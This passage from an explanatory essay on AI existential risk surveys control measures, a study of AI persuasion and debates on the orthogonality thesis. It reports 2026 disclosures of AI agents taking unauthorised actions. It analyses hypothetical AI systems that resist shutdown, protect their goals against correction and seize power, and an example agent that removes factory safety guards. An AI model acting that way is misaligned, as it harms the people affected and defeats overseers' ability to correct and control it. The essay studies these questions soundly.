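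Narayanan and Kapoor think a loss of control would take two steps. AI systems would first become capable enough to acquire great power, then use it against us. Many people who worry about superintelligence think the first step is hard to prevent, so they try to ensure that powerful systems have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. They recommend auditing systems before use, monitoring them while they run, cutting them off automatically when they do something unsafe, and giving each one access only to what its task requires. They think companies will mostly do this out of self-interest. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from a shop, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it manage a factory.

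Kapoor makes a similar point in a podcast episode described by the Carnegie Endowment, saying that even capable systems need people and institutions to make certain choices before they can wield power in the real world. This is probably true for now, but people may make those choices. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at cautious ones such as hospitals. It cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions, and another in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. That is reasonable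 for an essay on the economy, but it leaves a serious gap in an answer to premise 2, since armies are one of the most direct means of control.

The controls have also failed at times. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against outside organisations. These failures show that a company's self-interest has not always been enough to produce better controls, though such controls may still be possible.

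People will also have AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. Grace gives the example of an AI agent that makes art. It would be much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using an AI image generator in late 2022. She thinks a fully independent agent might have only a small advantage in rare, important decisions, when a person has time to consult a tool, and a larger one in quick decisions.

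This defence could fail if many real tasks turn out to be like chess, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect that few will. They agree that a human working with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever move it suggests. In such tasks, people would keep their formal authority but would be following advice they could not judge, so their safety would depend on whether the tools were trustworthy.

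A less intelligent player can sometimes win by committing in advance, like the driver in the Hawk-Dove game who visibly cannot swerve. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives this example and also mentions a Cold War argument for making nuclear retaliation automatic. Once a country has been hit, striking back gains it nothing, so an enemy may doubt that the country's leaders would do it. A simple machine certain to retaliate would remove the doubt. Governments could similarly arrange to cut the power to any data centre whose AI systems disobeyed certain orders, and a superintelligence could not escape that threat just by reasoning better.

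But such a threat works only if the system cannot disable the switch and the disobedience is obvious. On the gradual route, there may never be a clear act of disobedience. Machines could also make commitments, and these might be more convincing than ours if others could inspect the machines' code.

### An experiment in persuasion

Persuasion is one route to power that researchers have been able to test. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that trained humans are already close to the limit of persuasive ability. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

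*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human experts in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The researchers were mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. A control group instead chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

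The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. One group was selected through a tournament of 1,154 people. Another was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research on them. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control conversations, and how much further the AI models moved them.

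| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but the debaters still finished about 4 points behind. The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a debater. Without those limits, it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

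In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They had already pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily, so a test of this kind may be weak evidence about persuading someone to do something dangerous. But the experiments count against both their broader view that skilled humans are close to the limit in persuasion and their claim that human slowness rarely matters outside tasks like chess.

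The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision. Fading would matter a great deal to a system that needed lasting public support, but less to one that needed an engineer to grant it access once.

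All the conversations were by text, with strangers who had agreed to take part. A minister deciding whether to trust an AI system with an army would have advisers, more time and much more to lose than £1. The models were also following the researchers' instructions, so the results show a skill that could be used to gain power, not an attempt to gain it.

None of this evidence comes from a superintelligence. A far more capable system might find methods of persuasion that no debater has thought of, or most people might not be persuadable much further. It might also find ways around the delays that slow research today, or run into others that thinking cannot shorten.

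## The orthogonality thesis: any goal with any level of intelligence

Machines that gained control would use it to pursue whatever goals they had. According to Premise 3, which relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the intelligence of AI agents would not determine their goals. If greater intelligence always brought good goals, we would have little reason to fear such machines.

Premise 3 requires only that people could build a highly intelligent agent with bad goals, and this modest form of the thesis is probably true. The arguments for the thesis do not show that bad goals are likely, although many people read it as this much stronger claim.

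### Bostrom's formulation and its exceptions

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. He calls the two "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". The graph is only an illustration, since goals have no natural order along a line.

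The words "more or less" leave room for exceptions, and Bostrom mentions a few. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A system may also need enough processing power to use a goal in its decisions before it counts as having that goal. And a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2013) says in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. His counterexamples include an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient, and a goal whose description would fill five planets or take the agent twenty years to look up. He therefore defends the thesis only for goals that don't refer to the agent's own intelligence and aren't too complex to use. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* avoids the problem of complexity by claiming only that intelligence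 can serve any "compact" goal.

The thesis also covers impossible goals. As Armstrong points out, a mathematician can try to prove that classical logic is inconsistent, and will fail. Circular preferences are more of a problem for the thesis. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples would pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps would have the same fruit and three pence less. It is hard to see how a very capable agent could keep such preferences. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonality*, suspects that high intelligence rules out other goals too, in ways nobody has discovered yet. Yudkowsky replied that even if we exclude circular preferences, the possible agents still include both paperclip maximisers and friendly machines.

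*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that Bostrom's exceptions defeat the thesis as he words it, because they rule out indefinitely many goals. It also notes that he called these constraints "weak" in 2012 and dropped the word in his 2014 book. The criticism of the wording is fair, but it offers little reassurance. Ruling out indefinitely many goals can still leave infinitely many, just as removing every even number leaves all the odd ones. Making paperclips is a simple goal that does not mention intelligence, so the exceptions don't exclude it. If anything, a limit on complexity would be more likely to exclude human values, which are far more complicated, although our brains show that a mind can hold them.

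### Four claims with one name

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least four different claims:

- *Possibility*: highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist.
- *Equal difficulty*: an intelligent agent with a strange goal is no harder to build than one with a sensible goal.
- *Indifferent training*: the methods that developers use are as likely to produce one goal as another.
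- *Likely harm*: highly intelligent AI agents will probably have bad goals.

Bostrom's thesis makes only the possibility claim. He thinks simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. Armstrong expects developers' methods to aim at a narrow part of the range of possible goals. Even *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's very pessimistic book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that the thesis implies nothing about how easy it is to create an AI with one goal or another.

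The possibility claim does not imply that harm is likely. A car manufacturer could connect the brake pedal to the accelerator, however powerful the engine, but manufacturers don't do this because nobody wants such a car. To estimate how many cars have dangerous brakes, we would have to study how factories work and how often they make mistakes. Similarly, to estimate how many AI systems will have bad goals, we have to study how developers train them.

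Some people argue that AI is likely to cause harm, not merely capable of it, by treating an AI system's goal as a random draw. Most possible goals leave no place for human beings, so one drawn at random would almost certainly be bad for us. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds this reasoning in a comment by Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. Miles asked why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason. But developers are aiming at the target, which is a specific reason, though its strength depends on how well their methods work.

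The post's author also ran two polls on what the thesis means. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, and a comment under the second poll may have influenced the answers. The confusion is understandable because some people who work with statistics use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which suggests a claim about what is likely.

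*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) makes the opposite mistake. It finds that modern language models agree with people far more than the machines in science fiction do, and concludes that this challenges the orthogonality thesis and makes the paperclip story unlikely. The result is evidence about what today's training produces, so it counts against indifferent training and perhaps against likely harm. But it doesn't show that a badly behaved model would be impossible to build.

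Premise 3 needs the possibility claim to cover agents that people could actually build, since a mind that could exist only in mathematics would not threaten anyone. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page that Yudkowsky edited, uses the term *implementation dependence* for the claim that the methods available to people are varied enough to produce both AI systems that share our values and AI systems that do not. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a similarly modest claim, that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. Premise 4 adds the claim that bad goals are likely, which needs its own evidence.

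An agent's goals depend on how it is built, which is also a reason for hope. If high intelligence determined those goals, they might be bad, and careful design could not change them.

### Hume on belief and desire

Bostrom finds support for the thesis in David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Suppose two guests at a party both believe that the last train leaves at eleven. One leaves because she wants to sleep in her own bed, while the other stays because he doesn't mind sleeping on the sofa. Studying the timetable more closely would not make him leave. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every fact, including facts about what is good, and still not act on them if it lacked a suitable desire.

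Arbital uses a related idea of Hume's, that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. For example, the fact that it is sunny does not imply that I ought to go outside, unless I add a premise like "it is good to get some sun". A paperclip maximiser only needs to know how many paperclips each plan would produce, which is a factual question, so it never needs a conclusion about what it ought to do. It could therefore be right about every fact without considering what is good.

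Philosophers still disagree about Hume's theory. Some think that a person who sincerely believes an act is wrong must feel at least some motivation to avoid it. Bostrom gives three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if beliefs can motivate:

1. The agent might have other desires that are strong enough to override the motivating beliefs.
2. Even extremely high intelligence might not lead an agent to form those beliefs.
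3. People might build a system so unlike us that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires, but that still finds effective ways to reach a goal.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that one could believe these things, but might also reasonably reject them. That is true, but overriding desires, at least, are easy to find in people. Many smokers believe they ought to quit for their children's sake and feel moved by that belief, but their desire to smoke is stronger.

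A superintelligence that never formed beliefs about ethics is harder to imagine, because it would need to know a lot about ethics to predict and persuade people. But it could know what people consider wrong without considering anything wrong itself, much as an atheist can be an expert on canon law. A mind with no beliefs or desires is the most speculative of the three possibilities, but the thesis holds if any one of them is right.

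### Future Tuesdays

Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to separate intelligence from rationality. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except those that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, but when a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. Parfit called this attitude *Future-Tuesday-Indifference*.

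Suppose this man needs a tooth out. He can have it done on Wednesday with an injection that stings a little, or on Tuesday with no anaesthetic. He books Tuesday, and he plans this horrible appointment very well. He checks the dentist's reviews and works out his route. He predicts that he will want to run away, so he asks a friend to drive him there and refuse to take him home early.

Parfit thought this attitude was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since his argument only requires that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. The thesis is about skill in reaching goals, whereas philosophers often use "rationality" for something more demanding, such as caring about the right things. Perhaps a fully rational agent would have good goals, but a superintelligence might not be fully rational in that sense. If it could outwit us, it would be dangerous whether or not it was rational.

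Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the wider argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They think the claim that a superintelligence would escape our control refers to *general* intelligence like ours but greater, which would include the ability to reflect on and revise one's goals. The claim that intelligence can go with any goal refers to *instrumental* intelligence, which is only the ability to find ways to reach the goals one has. If the meaning changes between premises, the conclusion does not follow.

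One can avoid the change of meaning by using the instrumental sense throughout. Müller and Cannon consider this and doubt that a purely instrumental system would be an existential risk. They point out that AlphaZero is superhuman at chess and Go but knows nothing beyond the board. AlphaZero's limitation is its lack of breadth, though. A system that planned as well in engineering, finance and war as AlphaZero does at Go could be extremely dangerous without ever questioning its goals. Müller and Cannon also suspect that such broad skill would require an understanding of ethical reflection. It probably would, because the system would have to predict people who reflect, but understanding how others revise their goals is different from revising one's own.

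### One planner, two goals

Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by imagining that aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would remember to eat and do useful research along the way. A machine could do the same calculations and act on them without any payment, because the best way to make paperclips does not depend on why anyone wants them.

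The If Anyone Builds It supplement makes the same argument using the example of a machine that chooses its actions only by how many tiny titanium cubes they produce. A person who had to sell cubes to feed a family would not give up because cubes are boring, and neither would the machine. It might get full marks in an ethics exam, but its knowledge of ethics would not guide what it did.

Decision theory has a standard rule for such a planner:

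choose the action *a* that maximises Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), added up over all outcomes *o*

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is a number that represents how much the agent values that outcome. A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities more accurately and thinks of more possible actions. The rule works with any values of U.

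As an example, imagine an AI system that runs a paperclip factory overnight and has an order to finish by morning. Metal guards keep the workers' hands out of the machines, but they slow production down. The system has three options and predicts the following:

| Action | Order finished, nobody hurt | Order finished, a worker hurt | Order missed, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the guards off | 70% | 25% | 5% |
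| Leave the guards on | 78% | 2% | 20% |
| Shut the factory | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Now give these predictions to two agents with different values. For the *order-only* agent, finishing the order is worth 10 and missing it is worth 0, whether or not anyone gets hurt. For the *careful* agent, finishing safely is also worth 10 and missing the order is also worth 0, but finishing with a worker hurt is worth −100. The rule gives these totals:

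| Action | Order-only agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Take the guards off | 0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = **9.5** | 0.70 × 10 − 0.25 × 100 = −18 |
| Leave the guards on | 0.78 × 10 + 0.02 × 10 = 8 | 0.78 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = **5.8** |
| Shut the factory | 0 | 0 |

The order-only agent takes the guards off, and the careful agent leaves them on. If the careful agent valued an injury at −1,000, leaving the guards on would score −12.2, and the agent would shut the factory instead. So each of the three actions is the best choice for some set of values, even though the predictions and reasoning stay the same. The order-only agent knows that taking the guards off brings a one in four chance of an injury, but an injury does not affect its score.

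### When predicting and valuing are learned together

The thesis looks obvious in the factory example because the predictions and the values are in separate tables. Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true of a machine built this way, since its designers could replace one set of values with another. But he adds that many designs, including neural networks, have no separate part for values. Today's most capable AI systems are built on neural networks.

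*Orthogonality is expensive*, a post by a writer who goes by Beren, explains why developers often don't keep a system's goal separate from its skills. A planner that works out the consequences of every option at every step needs an enormous amount of computing. Training a system by trial and reward until it goes more or less directly from observation to action takes much less. But the system's skills then depend on the reward it trained with, and may be of little use for a different one. Beren sees full separation as one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency.

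Suppose developers trained a system to run the factory in this way and rewarded it only for finished orders. The order-only agent in the tables predicted injuries but gave them no weight, whereas a trained system might never learn to notice a hand near a machine, because noticing would not have increased its reward. If so, developers could not make it careful by changing a number from 10 to −100, because it would have no prediction about injuries to attach the number to.

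*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar point about living things. It criticises the orthogonality thesis for assuming that intelligence and values are absolutely separate, and argues that evolved intelligence is full of values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This describes animals well, but it does not show that their values are kind. A fox's values, for example, lead it to kill hens. The possibility claim also does not require intelligence and values to be cleanly separate within each mind. If developers cannot change a finished system's goal, they can still train another system from scratch with a different reward.

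The mixing of knowledge and values is a better objection to the claim of equal difficulty. Arbital defends a strong form of the thesis, on which pursuing a goal for its own sake is no harder than working out how to achieve it. In a discussion under the page, Yudkowsky said he would count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95 per cent as efficient in its thinking as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said that 99 per cent confidence in this was far too high. He suggested, for example, that a powerful system might need constant effort to stop parts of itself from spreading at the expense of its overall goal. He also thought that, if the strong form failed, human values were much more likely than paperclip-making to be the harder goal to pursue, so the failure could be bad for humans.

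Small differences in efficiency might matter little. Christiano considered two projects competing to take over the world. The more productive one wins, but luck commonly doubles or halves a project's productivity. On his figures, a project with a 5 per cent handicap would still win about 48 per cent of the time. A strange goal would therefore not make an agent safe just by making it slightly less efficient.

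Bad goals could also be harder to correct if a system's values can't be separated from its knowledge. If the two were stored in separate tables, an engineer who disliked the machine's choices could edit its values and keep all its knowledge. But the engineer might have to retrain much of a trained system, and could not easily check whether the old goal was gone.

### What people could build

Armstrong's argument is useful because most of it does not assume a separate list of values. He begins with brilliant scientists, from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with homemade bombs. These cases suggest that intelligence does not determine a person's ethics. But human minds are similar to one another, so Armstrong needs an argument that also covers machines.

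Armstrong first asks which agents could exist. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, would work with any goal whose achievement can be measured, but no computer could run it. Armstrong imagines asking an agent like AIXI to design a real-world machine that would pursue some goal. If it could succeed, then such a machine can exist, even though the agent that designed it cannot exist. He also points out that a rich and highly motivated human society would itself be an efficient agent. Anyone who thinks that no efficient agent could have the goal of making paperclips must therefore think that such a society could not pursue that goal, which is very hard to believe.

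Armstrong then says he thinks people who could build a human-level AI could probably give it a goal similar to any that a person has ever had. Threats would widen the range further, because most people would work hard at almost any goal if their life depended on it, and the threat would not make them less intelligent. Armstrong suggests building a machine that threatens itself in this way, with a simple part that measures progress and punishes failure, and a capable part that wants to avoid punishment. This would stop working if the capable part became clever enough to disable the simple one, so the argument is stronger for human-level machines than for superintelligent ones.

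Armstrong admits that the thesis looks most vulnerable for superintelligence, because the process that produces it might allow only certain goals. He distinguishes *convergence*, in which every superintelligence that people designed would end up with one of a small set of goals, from the weaker *incompleteness*, in which designers could not give a superintelligence goals from some large categories. He considers convergence very unlikely, since it would have to happen even to designers who expected it and did everything they could to prevent it. He finds incompleteness more plausible.

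His best argument about superintelligence concerns an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. An ordinary AI with any goal could ask the oracle about each of its options and choose the one that best served its goal. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. In the factory example, the oracle would supply the table of probabilities and the other machine would supply the values. Anyone who rejects the thesis for superintelligence therefore has to say that nobody could build an oracle.

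The oracle argument assumes that people can build a superhuman predictor whose answers are useful to someone with different goals. This might not be possible with systems that learn predictions and values together. But today's language models already answer questions about consequences for users with very different aims, so at least some predictive skill carries over from one goal to another. It is uncertain whether this would continue far beyond human ability, and Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents we could build but do not prove it.

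*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes how the thesis could be true in theory but nearly irrelevant in practice. Minds with alien goals might be possible but so hard to design that people could create a superintelligence only by copying human brains or imitating evolution. Or a machine might be unable to understand social behaviour without some real sense of social responsibility. In either case, people might never be able to build the paperclip maximiser. Even then, Premise 3 would probably hold, because people who could build only humanlike minds could still build one like Kaczynski's.

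## Whether a superintelligence would reason its way to moral goals

A paperclip maximiser might come to question its goal, just as someone who grows up in a family feud may carry it on for years and then ask whether it was ever worth it. A machine far more intelligent than we are should be better at ethics too, so it might work out that no number of paperclips is worth a human life, and stop. If every superintelligence would correct bad goals in this way, premise 3 would be false.

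This objection is serious, but it is too weak to rely on. It requires several disputed claims about ethics to all be true, and even then the morality a machine discovered might not favour humans. An agent that could question its final goal would also usually have a reason to keep it, but that reason applies only if the agent already judges everything by one settled goal. Nobody knows whether a real superintelligence would.

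### From moral truth to moral action

The objection goes like this:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover these truths.
3. Anyone who grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it.
4. A superintelligence would therefore be moved to act morally.

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Realists think slavery was wrong even in societies where everybody approved of it, just as the Earth went round the Sun even when everybody thought otherwise. Relativists think moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a person. Error theorists think all claims about right and wrong are false, just as atheists think all claims about what God wants are false. Expressivists think that someone who calls slavery wrong is mainly expressing an attitude to it.

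Moral sceptics deny that anyone could discover moral truths, even if there are some. A realist can also doubt that intelligence is enough to discover them. Aristotle, for example, thought that students of ethics needed a good upbringing first.

*Motivational internalism* is the view that anyone who makes a moral judgement is at least somewhat motivated to act on it. An internalist would be baffled by a man who said he knew he ought to visit his mother in hospital but felt no inclination to go. An externalist would find him unpleasant but understandable, because externalists think moral judgements motivate only people who also want to do what is right.

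In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) calls the combination of these claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He remarks that a universe where it held would be beautifully benign, because its laws would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter strives towards the good. This doesn't refute the objection, but it shows how much must be true for the objection to succeed.

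The philosopher Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey that included specialists in the foundations of ethics. About 65 per cent of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41 per cent internalism and 45 per cent externalism. If the answers were independent, about 27 per cent would be both realists and internalists (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

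Popularity is a reason not to be confident either way, though it doesn't settle a philosophical question. Häggström concludes that the objection should lower our estimate of the risk without bringing it to zero. Suppose someone thinks the risk would be 10 per cent if the objection were wrong, and gives the objection a one in five chance of being right. Even if a correct objection would remove the danger completely, their overall estimate of the risk would still be 8 per cent.

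### Clever people without moral concern

What philosophers call an *amoralist* would be someone like a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives her friends wise advice, but feels no motivation to do what she says people ought to do. Externalists use the amoralist as a counterexample to internalism.

Dung points out that internalists usually accept that someone could behave like the professor, but deny that she sincerely judges anything to be wrong. They might say that she uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong, or that she lacks the concept. Internalism in this sense is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about what intelligent beings will do. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude only that it had not meant what it said, which, Dung adds, is not comforting.

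His reply leaves the objector with a dilemma. If genuine moral judgement requires motivation, a very intelligent mind might not make such judgements, because it would need the motivation as well as the intelligence. If genuine judgement doesn't require motivation, the machine could know what is right and ignore it.

Psychopaths may be real examples of amoralists, people who know moral rules without being moved by them. If so, they show that amoralism is possible in humans, but not that it would remain possible in a far more intelligent mind. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, cites evidence that psychopaths also have cognitive deficits, which complicates the example even for humans. Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation may be linked to learning to respond to its other features. Engineers might then be unable to remove a system's moral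 sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems.

Railton's suggestion is more promising for the objector than internalism, because it concerns how minds develop rather than what words mean. Dung answers that a system could become excellent at moral reasoning without having moral goals. He says that a critic who wants to refute the orthogonality thesis would have to show that only agents with particular final goals can learn certain abilities. He considers it an open question whether developers could train the very broad abilities of a superintelligence with a wide variety of rewards.

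### A missing faculty

In replying to the moral realist, Bostrom grants for the sake of argument that there are moral facts every fully rational agent would understand, and that nobody could fully understand them without being motivated by them. He argues that an agent could still be superb at planning and prediction while lacking some other faculty that full rationality, or full understanding of morality, requires.

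He doesn't say what the faculty might be, but the capacity to suffer is one candidate. A machine that had never felt pain could know which nerves fire when a child burns her hand, how loudly she will scream and what her parents will do next, but it might still not understand what makes the burn bad.

The natural reply is that this would be a strange blind spot for a superintelligence. It might also make it harder for the superintelligence to outwit people, who act on their moral views.

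But a machine could work from what people *believe* about morality without sharing those beliefs, as an atheist can know canon law. The case that it would need to grasp moral truth is stronger if that truth itself shapes what people come to believe. If people turned against slavery partly because they saw that it was wrong, a mind that could not see this might be worse at predicting what they will condemn next. Even so, it could learn a lot from how moral views changed in the past, and it would not need to predict them a century ahead to take control.

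Defining superintelligence to include full moral understanding wouldn't make anyone safer. A machine without that understanding wouldn't count as a superintelligence, but it could be just as dangerous. Bales and colleagues suggest that "supercapability" might be a better label for what the argument requires.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon base a similar objection on their claim that the argument for existential risk switches between a general and an instrumental sense of "intelligence". Such a switch can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. For example, feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, but it doesn't follow that no feathers are dark, because "light" means "not heavy" in the first premise and "pale" in the second.

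Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the argument as they reconstruct it, but only if "intelligence" has a different sense in each. They object that no single sense of the word makes both premises true.

Humans, who are intelligent in the general sense, can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons. Someone who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could ask whether this was a good way to spend a life. An agent that is more intelligent in this sense should be able to ask the same question, so Müller and Cannon doubt that it could have just any goal.

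If "intelligence" is meant in the instrumental sense, Müller and Cannon find it hard to see how the machine becomes dangerous at all. Omohundro imagines a computer whose goal is to play the best possible chess. It works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and perhaps that it would be safest with no humans around. To reach these conclusions, it has to consider the world beyond chess moves. Müller and Cannon call this widening the *frame* and regard it as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is as the battle changes.

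They then list thoughts that a superintelligent Go program is supposed to have or not have. It can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and it can see that it won't win if someone turns it off. Yet it apparently never concludes that winning by better play is more honourable than bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. They ask why a program that can realise so much would stop before realising that it should reflect on its goals. They think any line between the thoughts it can have and the ones it can't would be arbitrary.

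### Whether instrumental intelligence is enough

The line is less arbitrary than it may seem, because the chess computer widens its frame to find better ways to win at chess. Reasoning about electricity can help it win, as reasoning about bishops can, but questioning whether chess is worth playing usually would not. Müller and Cannon's example fits this reply, since their general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war, and everything she reconsiders is a means to victory. A real general might also ask whether the war was just, but she would ask because she cared about justice as well as winning.

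Häggström adds that "accessible" is ambiguous, since it could refer to what an agent can consider or to what it would conclude. A superintelligent Go program could certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad, but whether it would conclude this depends on what "bad" means and whether the claim is true. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to reach false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

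If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone is not bad as long as the number of wins stays the same. If it means "reduces the total of pleasure minus suffering", the program may well agree that killing everyone is bad but see no relevance to winning at Go. Agreeing would change its behaviour only if there were an objective standard that motivated every intelligent agent that understood it. Müller and Cannon's charge therefore depends on the moral realist's objection and has the same problems.

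One can also answer them while using "intelligence" in the general sense. They describe four ways a superintelligence might keep a bad goal: it might be unable to reflect on goals, able to reflect but disinclined to, unwilling to revise a goal after reflecting, or unwilling to act on the revision. They think all four conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect, revise and act. But premise 3 is compatible with this fact, because it fails only if reflection would reliably lead to good goals, and human reflection doesn't reliably do so. Bales and colleagues point out that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without such a change of heart. These people had general intelligence, so they are evidence that the ability to reflect is poor protection at the human level, though they can't show what would happen far above it.

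Müller and Cannon also consider the reply that any goal is as good as any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. They say a supporter who takes this view could call extinction a risk only "in my ethics" and could not discuss the matter with someone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical about moral realism, yet he argues about ethics almost daily. Someone who thinks moral claims express attitudes can still be certain that killing everyone is wrong and try to prevent it.

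Müller and Cannon say they may have made a mistake, and that existential risk from AI is worth investigating because so much is at stake. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. This is a large concession, since a supporter of the five premises could describe a paperclip maximiser in much the same words.

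### Why an agent would protect its goal

If an agent could question its final goal, whether it gave that goal up would depend partly on how it judged the alternatives. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser wondering whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It predicts that keeping its goal would lead to a trillion paperclips, and switching to a thousand paperclips and thriving forests. Because it has not switched yet, it still judges these outcomes by the number of paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

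Bostrom calls this tendency *goal-content integrity*. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. This reasoning doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will revise whenever it learns something useful. Bostrom considers preserving final goals more basic, in a sense, than survival, because a program that can copy itself exactly need not mind losing one copy as long as the others share its goals.

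He lists four circumstances in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- *Signalling*: Other agents may refuse to make deals with an agent they can't trust. It could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let them verify that it had.
- *Other agents' preferences*: Others may care what goals it has, which can give it a reason to please them or to frustrate them.
- *Preferences about its own goals*: It may already want to become an agent that is motivated by compassion, for example.
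- *Storage costs*: Part of its goal may matter so rarely that it costs more to store and process than it is worth.

In each of the four cases, the agent changes its goals because the change serves goals it already has, not because it discovers that the old goal was wrong. Signalling is the most hopeful case for humans. A machine that needed our electricity might make itself trustworthy to get it, and if the change was real, it would keep its promises even after it had built its own power stations. But we would have to be able to tell a real change from a pretence.

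Threats can also change a goal. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain, if the maximiser obeys, and will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find if not. Obeying would lead to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its own goal. Häggström notes that the example seems to fail for an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial theory that some people favour partly because it might make agents immune to blackmail.

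### Deciding to have a child

People sometimes choose to change what they care about. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child. She may not particularly like children, but she predicts that she will come to love this one for its own sake. She knowingly gives herself a new final goal, and few people would call her unintelligent for it.

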